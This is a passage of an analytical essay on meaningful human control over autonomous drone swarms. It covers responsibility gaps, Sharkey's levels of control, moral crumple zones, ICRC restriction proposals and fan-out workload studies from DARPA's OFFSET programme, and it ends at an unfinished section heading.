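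The reasons can belong to designers, legislators or others in the chain, as well as to the commander. People can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. For example, a separate lane keeps a self-driving car away from cyclists it handles badly. Wood's night-time launch is a military example. Tracking does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who is guilty of deliberately using an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can still meet both conditions.

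Tracing requires that the system's behavior be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for what the system does. They may have this understanding well before the harm occurs, just as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash goes back to the decision to drink.

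In the example, an engineer knows that the classifier struggles with covered farm lorries, but assumes the commander will allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility for every strike, but takes "high confidence" to mean near certainty. Together they meet the requirements for tracing, but neither does alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, and it can arise even when nobody intends misuse. Spreading judgment over a weapon's life, as Trabucco recommends, does not close the gap unless somebody also brings the knowledge and the responsibility together.

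Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018. He argues that designating the safety driver as responsible would not alone have achieved tracing, because the responsible person also needs suitable training and a system that makes it feasible to act.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do this at present. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They also think users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make such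 checks impossible or unduly difficult. An orchestrator that discards the one drone's "civilian lorry" label makes such a check much harder.

Their account is less demanding than Article 36's in one way. Tracing requires someone to understand what the system can do, which a good briefing before launch might teach them, but it doesn't require anyone to know why the software picked a particular lorry.

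### What the human is there to do

How much a commander must know can also be decided by the roles the commander is meant to fill. Daniele Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), give the human three roles.

The first role is "fail-safe actor", someone who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. They argue that people are useful even if machines make fewer mistakes overall, because machines make different ones. Researchers have made image classifiers mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a human observer would spot at once. The second role is "accountability attractor". Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, so a commander who could not have foreseen a bizarre error has a good defence, and so may the engineers and officials behind the weapon. The human therefore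 has to know enough for a court to hold somebody responsible.

The third role, "moral agency enactor", means that a person, not an artefact, decides whether someone lives or dies. This role is the most disputed. The philosopher Susanne Burri compares a lethal robot to a lion, which shows no disrespect to its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this view reduces a decision about a life to checking that the target is legitimate. Readers who side with Burri can drop the third role, but the other two still require knowledge.

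Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that on-the-loop supervision may be acceptable only for weapons that defend against objects such as incoming missiles. For all other weapons, they think a human should choose the targets, with software at most suggesting options, unless states agree on an exception. They count swarming as a reason for more human control because it makes a weapon's behavior harder to predict. The example mission would therefore break their default rule.

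### Four tests of understanding

None of these papers gives a test of understanding that a commander could pass or fail. The four questions below are a synthesis of what the papers call for.

1. **Can the commander say what the swarm is doing and why?** Article 36 wanted the reason behind each suggested target, and Amoroso and Tamburrini want designers to make the machine's reasons available to its operators.
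2. **Can the commander predict how the swarm would respond to a change?** This is predictability in Roff and Moyes's sense, with Nozick's "would" added. It covers changes in the weather, the enemy and the commander's own orders.
3. **Can the commander notice a wrong report?** A fail-safe actor who cannot do this will not know when to act.
4. **Can the commander intervene in time, with a known effect?** A stop button counts only if the commander knows what will happen after pressing it.

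The fourth test resembles a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without that order. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they picture. For a swarm, that picture comes mostly from the summary. A commander who fails the third test can therefore fail the fourth without realising it, by sending an order that suits the situation they picture but not the real one.

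The four tests are matters of degree, and being in the loop rather than on it does not guarantee doing better on them. The person with the light bulb is in the loop but fails all four, while a crew defending its own ship is on the loop and might do well on all of them.

### Formal command without understanding

Suppose the commander of the 100 drones has done everything the rules require. Senior officials approved the swarm, and lawyers reviewed it. The commander passed the training course, signed the order, set the district and the time limit, and accepts responsibility for the result. The screen shows that all 100 drones are working, and the stop button works. Twenty-two minutes into the mission, a message appears on the screen: "Truck, treeline north of road, high confidence, strike in 35 seconds."

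The commander can read out the line that describes what the swarm is doing, but can explain why only by saying that the software classified the object as a truck. The screen did not show the conflicting label or the narrow score.

It has begun to rain, and farmers are covering their loads. The commander can't say how this will affect the number of nominations. The commander also doesn't know whether closing the northern half of the district would send the drones home or crowd them into the southern half.

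The report is wrong, and nothing on the screen suggests it.

Suppose the commander has a bad feeling anyway and decides to stop the attack. The line was 20 seconds old when it reached the screen, the commander takes ten seconds to decide, and the order takes ten more to reach the drone. The order therefore arrives after 40 seconds, which is five seconds too late. The commander may believe that it arrived in time, because the screen still showed 35 seconds when the line appeared.

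This commander has full formal command and was neither lazy nor reckless, but still fails all four tests. Longo (2026) describes the same position in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study mainly of drone swarms in disaster response. Operators may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt the system or read the situation differently. Longo warns that blame then tends to fall on the operator nearest the system, a position known as the "moral crumple zone".

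The swarm was right 54 times out of 60, and the commander's limits kept it inside the district. A defender of the view that command is enough could cite both facts. They show that the mission was fairly accurate and well contained, which the commander could have known beforehand from tests. But the commander added almost nothing during the flight. If armed forces accept that, they could do without a supervisor and call the weapon off the loop.

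### The objection from unpredictable brilliance

The main objection is that requiring people to understand an AI system may deprive armed forces of what they want from it, good decisions that people would not expect. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the commentators, and Fan Hui, a professional judging the match, thought it was bad. AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000, but it proved decisive. Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military AI to have it.

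He gives several reasons. Programs can practise far more than any human can. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played itself 4.9 million times. Programs also lack human habits and preferences. AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one, whereas many people would prefer the large win. An AI that won a series of simulated dogfights 5–0 favoured head-on gunshots, which human pilots avoid because they are so dangerous.

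Simpson writes about software that recommends plans to a headquarters, where a human accepts or rejects each one. It might recommend sending a tank into a town where any officer would send infantry. Such a plan looks wrong by the usual standards, so the commander cannot judge it on its merits and can only ask how reliable the software has been in general. The argument seems to apply more strongly to a swarm, which does not wait for approval. If commanders use only swarms whose choices they can foresee, they get a faster version of what they would have done anyway, while an enemy with fewer scruples gets the effective moves that no officer would have thought of.

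Simpson agrees with the advocates of understanding that a formal role can be empty. He imagines an operator who holds down a button while a defensive system engages 1,000 targets in five seconds. The operator is in the loop, but Simpson thinks it highly doubtful that they are responsible for any mistakes. He would, however, shift responsibility to the institutions that authorise and regulate the system rather than require the commander to understand more. He also thinks that commanders have a duty to follow the system's advice once their armed forces know that it does better.

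### How much understanding is enough

Nobody predicted AlphaGo's 37th move, but anyone who knew the rules could predict that the program would place one stone on an empty point and that it was trying to win. A bad move could at worst lose the game. Advocates of understanding can ask for similarly predictable limits on a swarm. The commander would have to know what kinds of objects the swarm will attack, where, what makes it stop and in what conditions it goes wrong. The swarm could then choose its own routes, formations and timing, however strange they look. Roff and Moyes similarly ask for technology that is predictable "within certain understood parameters".

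This reply saves much of the advantage but not all of it, because some brilliant moves would be choices of target. A swarm might ignore a column of tanks and attack one unremarkable fuel truck, without which the tanks will stop an hour later. A commander who has to know why each target matters could lose the chance to make that strike. A surprising route can also matter to civilians if it takes armed drones low over a village.

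Invented figures can roughly illustrate the trade-off. Suppose ten of the 60 nominations make no sense to the commander. Four are disguised enemy vehicles, and six are civilian vehicles the software has misidentified. A commander who vetoes everything they don't understand loses four of the 54 real targets, about 7%, and spares the six civilian vehicles. Most people would probably accept that trade-off.

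But that calculation holds only if mistakes look strange, and the lorry was reported as "Truck, treeline north of road, high confidence", which is what the commander expects to read. If all six mistakes look that ordinary and only the disguised vehicles look odd, a commander following the same policy gives up four real targets and still destroys six civilian vehicles. So Simpson's objection succeeds against a commander who treats "I wouldn't have done that" as a sign of error. The third test instead requires a way to find out that a report is wrong even when it looks normal.

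War also differs from Go in how people learn the result. Everyone could see who won the second game, but a commander may be unable to tell a brilliant choice from a blunder until somebody checks the result. Simpson concedes that nobody can know in advance whether a surprising plan is riskier than an ordinary one, and that even afterwards the result of the plan not chosen stays unknown. He says that a track record from training helps, but that the real enemy adapts.

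The literature does not specify precisely how much understanding is enough. Kozlovski asks whether a responsible person needs to know how a system typically behaves or needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and says that the tracking-and-tracing framework is deliberately vague about this so that it can fit different settings. For Horowitz and Scharre, a person needs to know enough to judge whether the particular attack is lawful. This seems the more useful guide because the requirement rises with the danger to civilians. A missile-defence crew at sea needs to know little about any one incoming object, whereas a commander hunting trucks in farmland needs to know what the classifier confuses with trucks, whether those things are present that day, and how a mistake would be discovered.

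Simpson's alternative is to make institutions responsible, but this also requires somebody who understands. He and Vincent Müller hold that autonomous weapons are permissible only if they put non-combatants at less risk than armed forces without them would, and at as little risk as the technology allows. To know whether a swarm meets that condition, the institution needs a record of whom the swarm has hit that does not come from the swarm itself.

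## The view that supervising a swarm cannot give real control

Some critics think that a person who watches a swarm and can veto its attacks has control in name only. Advocates of meaningful human control generally assume that a commander could understand a swarm well enough with the right training, displays and limits. These critics doubt that, and they also doubt that better supervision will help, because the problem is how people think and how fast the machines work. If they are right, states should ban such weapons or tightly restrict their use, and stop treating human supervision as the main safeguard. Some people whose work supports this case do not draw that conclusion.

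### A veto under time pressure

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, starts from a standard distinction in psychology. People use fast, automatic reasoning for routine tasks such as riding a bicycle, and slow, deliberate reasoning for hard decisions. Deliberate reasoning takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning starts first, and a person with no time to deliberate must rely on it.

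Sharkey describes four ways in which automatic reasoning can go wrong in targeting. People settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous scene without doubting it. They invent intentions, so that men loading muckrakes onto a truck seem to be loading rifles. They tend to accept what a computer suggests. They also ignore missing evidence, so a man firing a rifle at a wolf that is hunting his goats looks hostile to anyone who hasn't looked around and seen the wolf.

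The line "Truck, treeline north of road, high confidence, strike in 35 seconds" makes all four mistakes more likely. It gives a single interpretation, from a computer, and a commander with 35 seconds left is unlikely to ask what it leaves out, which here is the competing label and the driver who was unloading feed ten minutes earlier.

Sharkey ranks human control in five levels:

| Level | What the human does | Sharkey's verdict |
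|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses targets from a list that a program provides | Acceptable if there is time to deliberate |
| 3 | Must approve a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has limited time to veto a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Plays no part in selecting or attacking the target | Unacceptable |

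On-the-loop supervision is level 4 on Sharkey's scale. Adding an approval button would only move the swarm to level 3, which he also rejects because he thinks people approve wrong recommendations too readily.

He also objects that a veto lets the attack go ahead unless somebody acts, which he argues undermines presumptions in the law of armed conflict that protect civilians. Suppose the commander of the 100 drones has time to examine only 20 of the 60 nominations, picked at random. On average, four of the six misclassified vehicles will be among the other 40. Under a veto, the swarm destroys those four along with 36 real targets. Under an approval rule, it attacks none of the 40, so the commander's lack of time leads to missed targets rather than harm to civilians.

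Fast judgment can still be good judgment. Sharkey's own examples of automatic reasoning include playing tennis, and good players return a serve without deliberating. They can learn from their mistakes because they see at once where the ball lands. An experienced operator might develop similarly reliable instincts about trucks, given similar feedback. A commander who hears about the results of a strike only from the swarm will not find out about most mistakes, and so cannot learn from them.

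Sharkey's conditions for real control are also very demanding. They include full awareness of the target area, which Horowitz and Scharre think commanders have never had. Someone could reject that standard and still accept Sharkey's point about the veto.

### Limits that training may not remove

Elke Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that people working inside a fast and opaque system cannot meet the conditions for moral responsibility. She takes these conditions from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had used to work out what designers should aim for. To take moral responsibility for an attack, a person needs adequate knowledge of what may happen, and the process that leads to the decision must be their own. Schwarz sees three limits that prevent this.

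The cognitive limit builds on Sharkey's account. People also tend to treat a machine whose workings they can't see as an expert with intentions, and assume it has good reasons for what it does, as they would with a colleague. Schwarz accepts that training and long experience might correct this. But engineers keep updating the software, so the operator's understanding of how it behaves goes out of date. A commander who has learned that the classifier misclassifies tarpaulins may find that the next version misclassifies something else.

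The epistemic limit concerns what the software can represent and what its users can find out about it. Software can only use what somebody has turned into data, and Schwarz thinks this works better for chairs and cats than for enmity or social relations. She also cites studies in which driverless cars' vision systems detected darker-skinned pedestrians less reliably. An operator who knew a human commander's background and prejudices might recognise and object to orders that put darker-skinned people at greater risk, but operators have no comparable knowledge of a classifier.

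The temporal limit comes partly from speed. Schwarz quotes Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned that people who cannot keep pace with a machine "may not know until too late" when to turn it off. She adds that software that predicts and recommends creates a sense of urgency, which pushes people towards acting when they should deliberate. The countdown on the commander's screen is a simple example.

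Schwarz is "doubtful" that people can keep enough control to make a morally meaningful decision. She still thinks the legal demand for human control is useful, because it secures a minimum of human involvement.

Some of her three limits are easier to change than others. Armed forces could slow a swarm down, although they would lose much of what they wanted it for. The epistemic limit may be less severe before launch than during a mission, since researchers discovered the bias in driverless cars by testing them. Her argument therefore casts more doubt on control by the supervisor at the screen than on control by the institution that tests the weapon.

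### Blame without control

If the supervisor has little control, the usual reason for keeping one is that somebody must answer for the attack. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this can do harm. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, but this protects the system rather than the operator.

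One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed, so cooling water drained. The automated system had already shut the reactor down and had information about the water level, but the control room had no gauge that showed it directly. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, including in the control room's design, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

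The operators at Three Mile Island had full authority and working controls, but their intervention made things worse because the display misled them. If the farm lorry's driver dies, investigators will find that a commander had a veto and did not use it. They may pay less attention to the engineer who chose the training pictures or the staff officer who set the threshold at 0.65. That would reduce the pressure to fix the pictures or the threshold.

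People who think command is enough count the commander's accountability as part of control. Elish's case is a problem for them because it suggests that the public can hold someone accountable for an outcome that person barely controlled. It doesn't show that real control is impossible. Elish presents the idea as both a challenge and an opportunity for better design and regulation, and a central recommendation after Three Mile Island was to design control rooms around the people who use them. Engineers could fit a gauge to a reactor, but it is less obvious what the equivalent would be for a swarm over enemy territory.

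### Reliance on improving systems

Several recent writers argue that supervision gets worse as the technology improves. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that systems which reduce people's mental load also encourage them to hand over judgments they should keep. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the U.S. National Defense University, add that people question a system less once it has performed quickly and consistently. If the results of an attack are reported from the same data used to carry it out, commanders infer the outcome instead of observing it. They may then mistake the software's internal consistency for success and have no reason to doubt it again.

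Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", though they write about AI agents in general, not weapons. They draw on what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. For example, experienced programmers who supervise coding agents come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Mitchell et al. consider keeping a human in the loop a solution only "if the human can independently see into the loop".

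None of these works measures how people supervise swarms. Also, greater reliance on the system does not necessarily mean greater harm. Suppose that six of a mission's 60 nominations are wrong, and that an alert commander catches half of the errors, so three civilian vehicles are hit. Engineers then improve the classifier until only 1% of nominations are wrong, and the commander relaxes and catches one error in ten. The average mission now has 0.6 wrong nominations and hits 0.54 civilian vehicles, so civilians are safer even though the commander's supervision prevents almost no strikes on them.

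The danger is greater if errors come in clusters. Suppose the improved classifier still misidentifies vehicles under tarpaulins, and on one wet day it nominates 60 covered farm vehicles as targets. The commander, who has seen about one error in every hundred nominations, is badly prepared for so many at once.

### What critics would ban and restrict

In November 2026 the main campaigners, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, called for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, contains a more detailed proposal of this kind.

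The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target humans directly. It would restrict the others in several ways:

- **Targets:** presumably only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships.
- **Scope:** limits on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale.
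- **Surroundings:** use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** a human who can intervene in time and deactivate the weapon.

Human supervision is therefore still required, but as one requirement among several, because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The ICRC argues that the user must judge at activation whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole mission. Nobody can do that unless strict limits keep the number of possible strikes small.

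Limits also reduce how much depends on the supervisor. In the example, a supervisor has to recognise each of the six misclassified vehicles on a screen within seconds. Sending the swarm only where there are no civilian vehicles prevents all six errors without the supervisor having to spot them. A shorter mission leaves less time for a bus to drive into the area. These limits still work when the radio link fails or the commander is tired.

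Wood uses much the same argument to defend weapons that nobody can recall. He would let commanders choose the limits, whereas the Red Cross wants a treaty to set them. The Red Cross's proposed rules would make the example mission illegal, and commanders could not use the swarm against enemy trucks parked among farms.

The Red Cross argues that complex swarms may behave in ways that emerge only from interactions among their members, so users can predict their performance only as probabilities. It concludes that such swarms, if based on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature and so already illegal. This conclusion seems hasty, because a gunner also knows only the probability that a shell will land within a given distance of its target. It matters more whether tests have established the probabilities for the conditions in which the weapon will be used, and that is much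 harder for a swarm facing an enemy who adapts.

### Replies to the case for a ban

Supervised defensive weapons have been in use for decades. The ICRC itself reports that a human supervises almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. A ship's crew with a few seconds to stop its guns has level 4 control, so this record counts against Sharkey's blanket rejection of that level. He, however, blames the Patriot missile system's shooting down of two allied aircraft in Iraq on the demand for a fast veto. His own committee has published a more flexible proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in which the control required depends on the mission, the place and the task. Critics can also answer that these weapons were tolerable more because of their narrow targets and empty surroundings than because of the supervisor.

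Kahn agrees that a human in the loop gives "a false sense of security" but recommends testing, training and better design rather than a ban. She points out that the U.S. Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches because the computer handles the launch more safely. The example shows that less human control can be safer, but it is an easy case because launches are much alike and the pilot knows within seconds whether one worked.

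A ban also needs a boundary that states can apply. When the Red Cross first proposed its rules in 2021, an expert told Defense One (2021) to expect a debate over what counts as "unpredictable". Every classifier makes some mistakes, so a treaty would have to specify how many are acceptable, in what conditions, and who measures them. Compliance would also be hard to verify. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but the only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be their settings. The ban on targeting people is clearer, but it wouldn't cover a swarm that targets trucks, even though the attack would also kill the drivers.

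Finally, rivals may break the limits or never accept them. About 100 countries supported binding rules at the Geneva talks, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the talks ended in November 2026 without any, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A state that accepted limits could face an enemy whose swarms have none. Critics can reply that the duty to protect civilians doesn't depend on what the enemy does, and that the limits would still allow swarms to attack warships at sea. The disadvantage would be mostly in missions among civilians, and there is no good public evidence of how large it would be.

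### Five questions that divide the three views

People on all sides want some limits before launch, and many of them put little trust in a last-second veto. They disagree about how much a supervisor can add and whether a commander can do without understanding. Much of that disagreement depends on five questions:

1. **How much can one person follow?** If a commander can properly examine 60 nominations in 40 minutes, Sharkey's argument from time pressure loses much of its force.
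2. **Is the summary evidence about the system?** A commander can learn from a summary only if it would look different when the swarm goes wrong.
3. **Do people catch the machine's errors?** A veto protects civilians only if supervisors notice mistakes that the display does not flag.
4. **What does the law demand?** A commander may have to know about each target, or only to judge the mission as a whole before launch.
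5. **Can the loss of understanding be repaired?** If independent channels or a slower pace can restore it at a bearable cost, the case for a ban weakens. If they can't, states have to choose between strict limits and command without understanding.

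## How many drones one person can follow

A hundred drones filming for 40 minutes record almost 67 hours of video. No commander can watch all of it during the mission, and an army that hired enough people to watch it would lose much of the benefit of a swarm. The commander would need summaries even if the radio links were perfect. How many drones a person can follow without summaries depends on how much attention each one needs.

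### The fan-out estimate

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced a measure called fan-out in 2003, and Jacob Crandall and colleagues developed it further. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working at an acceptable level. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below that level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working well again, including the time to find out what it has been doing. The formula is:

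fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The added 1 is the robot the person is currently attending to. Suppose a robot can work alone for 180 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. The person can attend to nine others in those 180 seconds, so fan-out is 10. To run 100 such robots, the person would have to deal with each one in about 1.8 seconds (180/99), which is barely enough time to find it on a screen.

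Measured times give similar numbers. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality interface for supervising drones, used fan-out to decide how many drones to give each participant. In pilot studies of an inspection task, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Roughly half of these interactions were take-offs after charging, which took the pilot about 5 seconds. The others took about 38 seconds if the pilot flew the drone by hand, or about 51 seconds if the pilot replanned its route. This gives nine to twelve drones per person, depending on the mix of manual flying and replanning.

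An earlier study by Olsen and Wood, described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), found that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in a simulated search. They expected the number to depend heavily on the task. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, likewise consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for all settings. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, proposed modelling how a team's make-up and the system's design affect the team's performance.

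Averages also don't show when several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one person would be looking after ten robots that are learning to handle objects. On the most demanding of four tasks, a robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, so ten robots would take up about 31% of the person's time. The paper warns that such averages put no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. A robot on a workbench can pause until help arrives, but an armed drone that strikes unless vetoed will go ahead if its supervisor is too busy to veto the strike in time.

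### Commanding the swarm as a group

Fan-out assumes that each robot needs its own share of attention. In a true swarm, the commander gives one order, such as "search the northern half", and the software divides the work. Giving the order to 100 drones takes about as long as giving it to 10, so the fan-out formula no longer sets a useful upper limit. Hunt and colleagues explain that researchers call the aim of keeping the operator's workload from growing with the swarm "scale invariance", and pursue it by removing details about individual machines from what the operator has to handle.

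A commander who directs the drones as a group knows less about each one. If one group order takes 30 seconds of the 200-second cycle in the example above, the remaining 170 seconds are enough to look at eight drones for 20 seconds each. The commander knows the other 92 only through the summary. Heatmaps and similar displays reduce workload by leaving out low-level detail, but Hunt and colleagues point out that operators often still need access to individual robots, for example to diagnose a fault.

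Fan-out is also a poor measure of control over a weapon, because it rises as the weapon needs less attention and would be infinite for a weapon that needed none. Neglect time ends when a robot stops performing acceptably, and somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable. A drone that has mistaken a farm lorry for a military truck still flies normally, keeps to its area and sends no request for help. If acceptable performance means only flying and searching well, the commander can safely neglect that drone. Engineers can raise fan-out by making drones better at avoiding collisions without making them better at recognising trucks.

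### The time budget of the example mission

The commander would need the whole example mission to spend 40 seconds on each nomination. The commander could instead spend 24 seconds on each of the 100 drones, or 8 seconds on each of the 300 objects the software classifies, but has time for only one of the three. If lost links, returning drones and calls from headquarters take up a quarter of the mission, the commander has 30 seconds left for each nomination.

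Whether that is enough depends on what a check involves. Reading one line and glancing at a small picture might take ten seconds. Comparing the picture with a map, asking whether anyone lives on the farm and sending another drone for a second look could easily take two minutes. At two minutes each, the commander can check 20 of the 60 nominations. Checking all 60 would take two hours of work, so finishing in the same time would require three people doing nothing else. Checking all 300 classifications, including the 240 objects that the software did not nominate, would require 15 people.

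These figures assume that nominations are evenly spaced, which is the easiest case. If they arrived at random at the same average rate, 0.875 every 35 seconds, at least one more would appear during the lorry's 35-second countdown about 58% of the time, and two or more about 22% of the time. Vehicles gather in villages and along roads, so real nominations would probably be more bunched than this. Twenty nominations in four minutes would leave the commander 12 seconds for each.

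People who supervise software agents have a similar problem. Mitchell and colleagues write that these agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that users who must approve repeated prompts stop paying close attention.

### One commander with a hundred vehicles

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had teams deploy swarms in mock towns on army training grounds. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" after studying the commanders of their team's swarm during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

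Small drones and ground robots searched the town for intelligence, explosives, hostile fighters and a high-value target. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a building with no view of the swarm. The commander launched a prepared mission plan and then added "tactics", such as surveying a building, for which the software could choose the vehicles. In an interview for Engineering Out Loud's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said that one person could not drive so many vehicles individually, and compared the tactics to the plays a quarterback selects and adjusts in American football.

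The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, mostly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Over twelve shifts shared by two commanders, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, reached the level they defined as overload. The longest period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and occurred while the commander was trying to issue orders despite persistent communication failures. In the example mission, about six nominations would arrive in that time.

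On 16 November, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles out of 91 real and 30 simulated ones. The highest workload estimate of the whole exercise came seven minutes into the shift, when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked over the launch area and whether those coming back had finished their task or were out of action. The longest overload of the shift, three minutes and 35 seconds, came while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Issuing orders also caused peaks. Important visitors were watching for the first 35 minutes, and stress, which raises heart rate, probably inflated some of the estimates. Still, the commander had little trouble launching the swarm and was under the most strain when trying to establish what it was doing.

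Attending to vehicles individually was demanding, as the fan-out formula would predict. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one. In one shift they had to launch only simulated drones from an area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

Several features of the exercise made the commander's job easier than it would be in war. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. Other people changed batteries and watched for accidents, and a team member often told the commander which tactics to issue. The targets were printed tags, which the drones' software matched to a list, so the commander never had to judge whether a truck was military. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the workload may increase with a system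 that recognises real objects and makes more errors or gives confidence scores that the commander has to interpret.

The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload. Instead, they used an average from a model of one person supervising one unmanned aircraft. That average may be badly wrong for someone whose main job is to watch a display of a hundred vehicles.

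The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it "not very useful" outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles kept losing contact. One commander recalled a period when position reports also failed, arriving at least half a minute late. The team kept assigning tasks, knowing that neither the display nor the software that passed on the orders had accurate information, which the commander described as "flying blind".

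### Long periods with little to do

A supervisor can also have too little work. MIT News describes operators of the Predator, an armed American drone, who spend most of their shifts watching and waiting, for up to 12 hours at a time. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) simulated this kind of work. Participants supervised several unmanned vehicles for four hours, while sometimes imperfect scheduling software needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

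The participants were distracted for almost half of the time but could still perform well. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the experiment. The second-best scored only 1% below the winner by switching attention back just often enough to help the software when necessary. But Hart's *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control* found that less vigilant operators did worse on a simulated mission to search for, track and destroy targets with an automated planner.

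Brief, well-timed attention may be enough when a system signals that it needs help, but it is less useful when the system makes a mistake without signaling. In the example mission, a commander who looked away for ten minutes would miss 15 nominations on average. That mission is probably too busy for the commander to get bored, but a swarm could patrol a border all night and nominate three vehicles in the last five minutes. After hours with almost nothing to do, its commander would have less than two minutes for each decision.

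### Tasking a swarm and judging it

The word "supervise" can mean assigning work to a hundred vehicles without becoming overloaded, or judging what each of them is doing. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers "Absolutely" without separating the two. The OFFSET programme is good evidence that trained commanders with prepared plans can assign work to that many vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), about another swarm in the programme, asks whether a single operator can command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres, which is also a question about assigning work. Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload but did not test whether they could correctly say what a particular vehicle was doing and why.

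Hunt and colleagues came a little closer to testing this in 2026. In two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Small changes in swarm size from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones or more. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people rated a task as harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions.

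The vanishing-drone test was very different from a military mission. The participants were not trained operators, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often report a missing drone automatically. They expect software to do most monitoring in practice, which would free people to deal with new problems. But software can report only the failures it detects, so it would not help in the case of the lorry, and each automatic alert adds another item to the summary.

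Adams defends leaving information off the display. In her interview, she compared the commander to someone using a cash machine, who does not need to know how the bank moves the money. This is sensible advice for reducing workload, since a commander who tried to follow everything would do it badly. But people at a cash machine can count the notes, while the commander of a distant swarm often has no similar way to check what the system reports.

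Armed forces could share the work among more people, although sharing it also creates new work. On 18 November 2021, two OFFSET commanders ran the swarm together and split their part of the town between them. One thought this had lowered their own workload, and the estimates for that commander never reached overload. The other, whose workload the researchers did not record, felt busier than before, partly because it was hard to tell whose orders had caused something near the boundary.

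## How the system shapes the summary its commander reads

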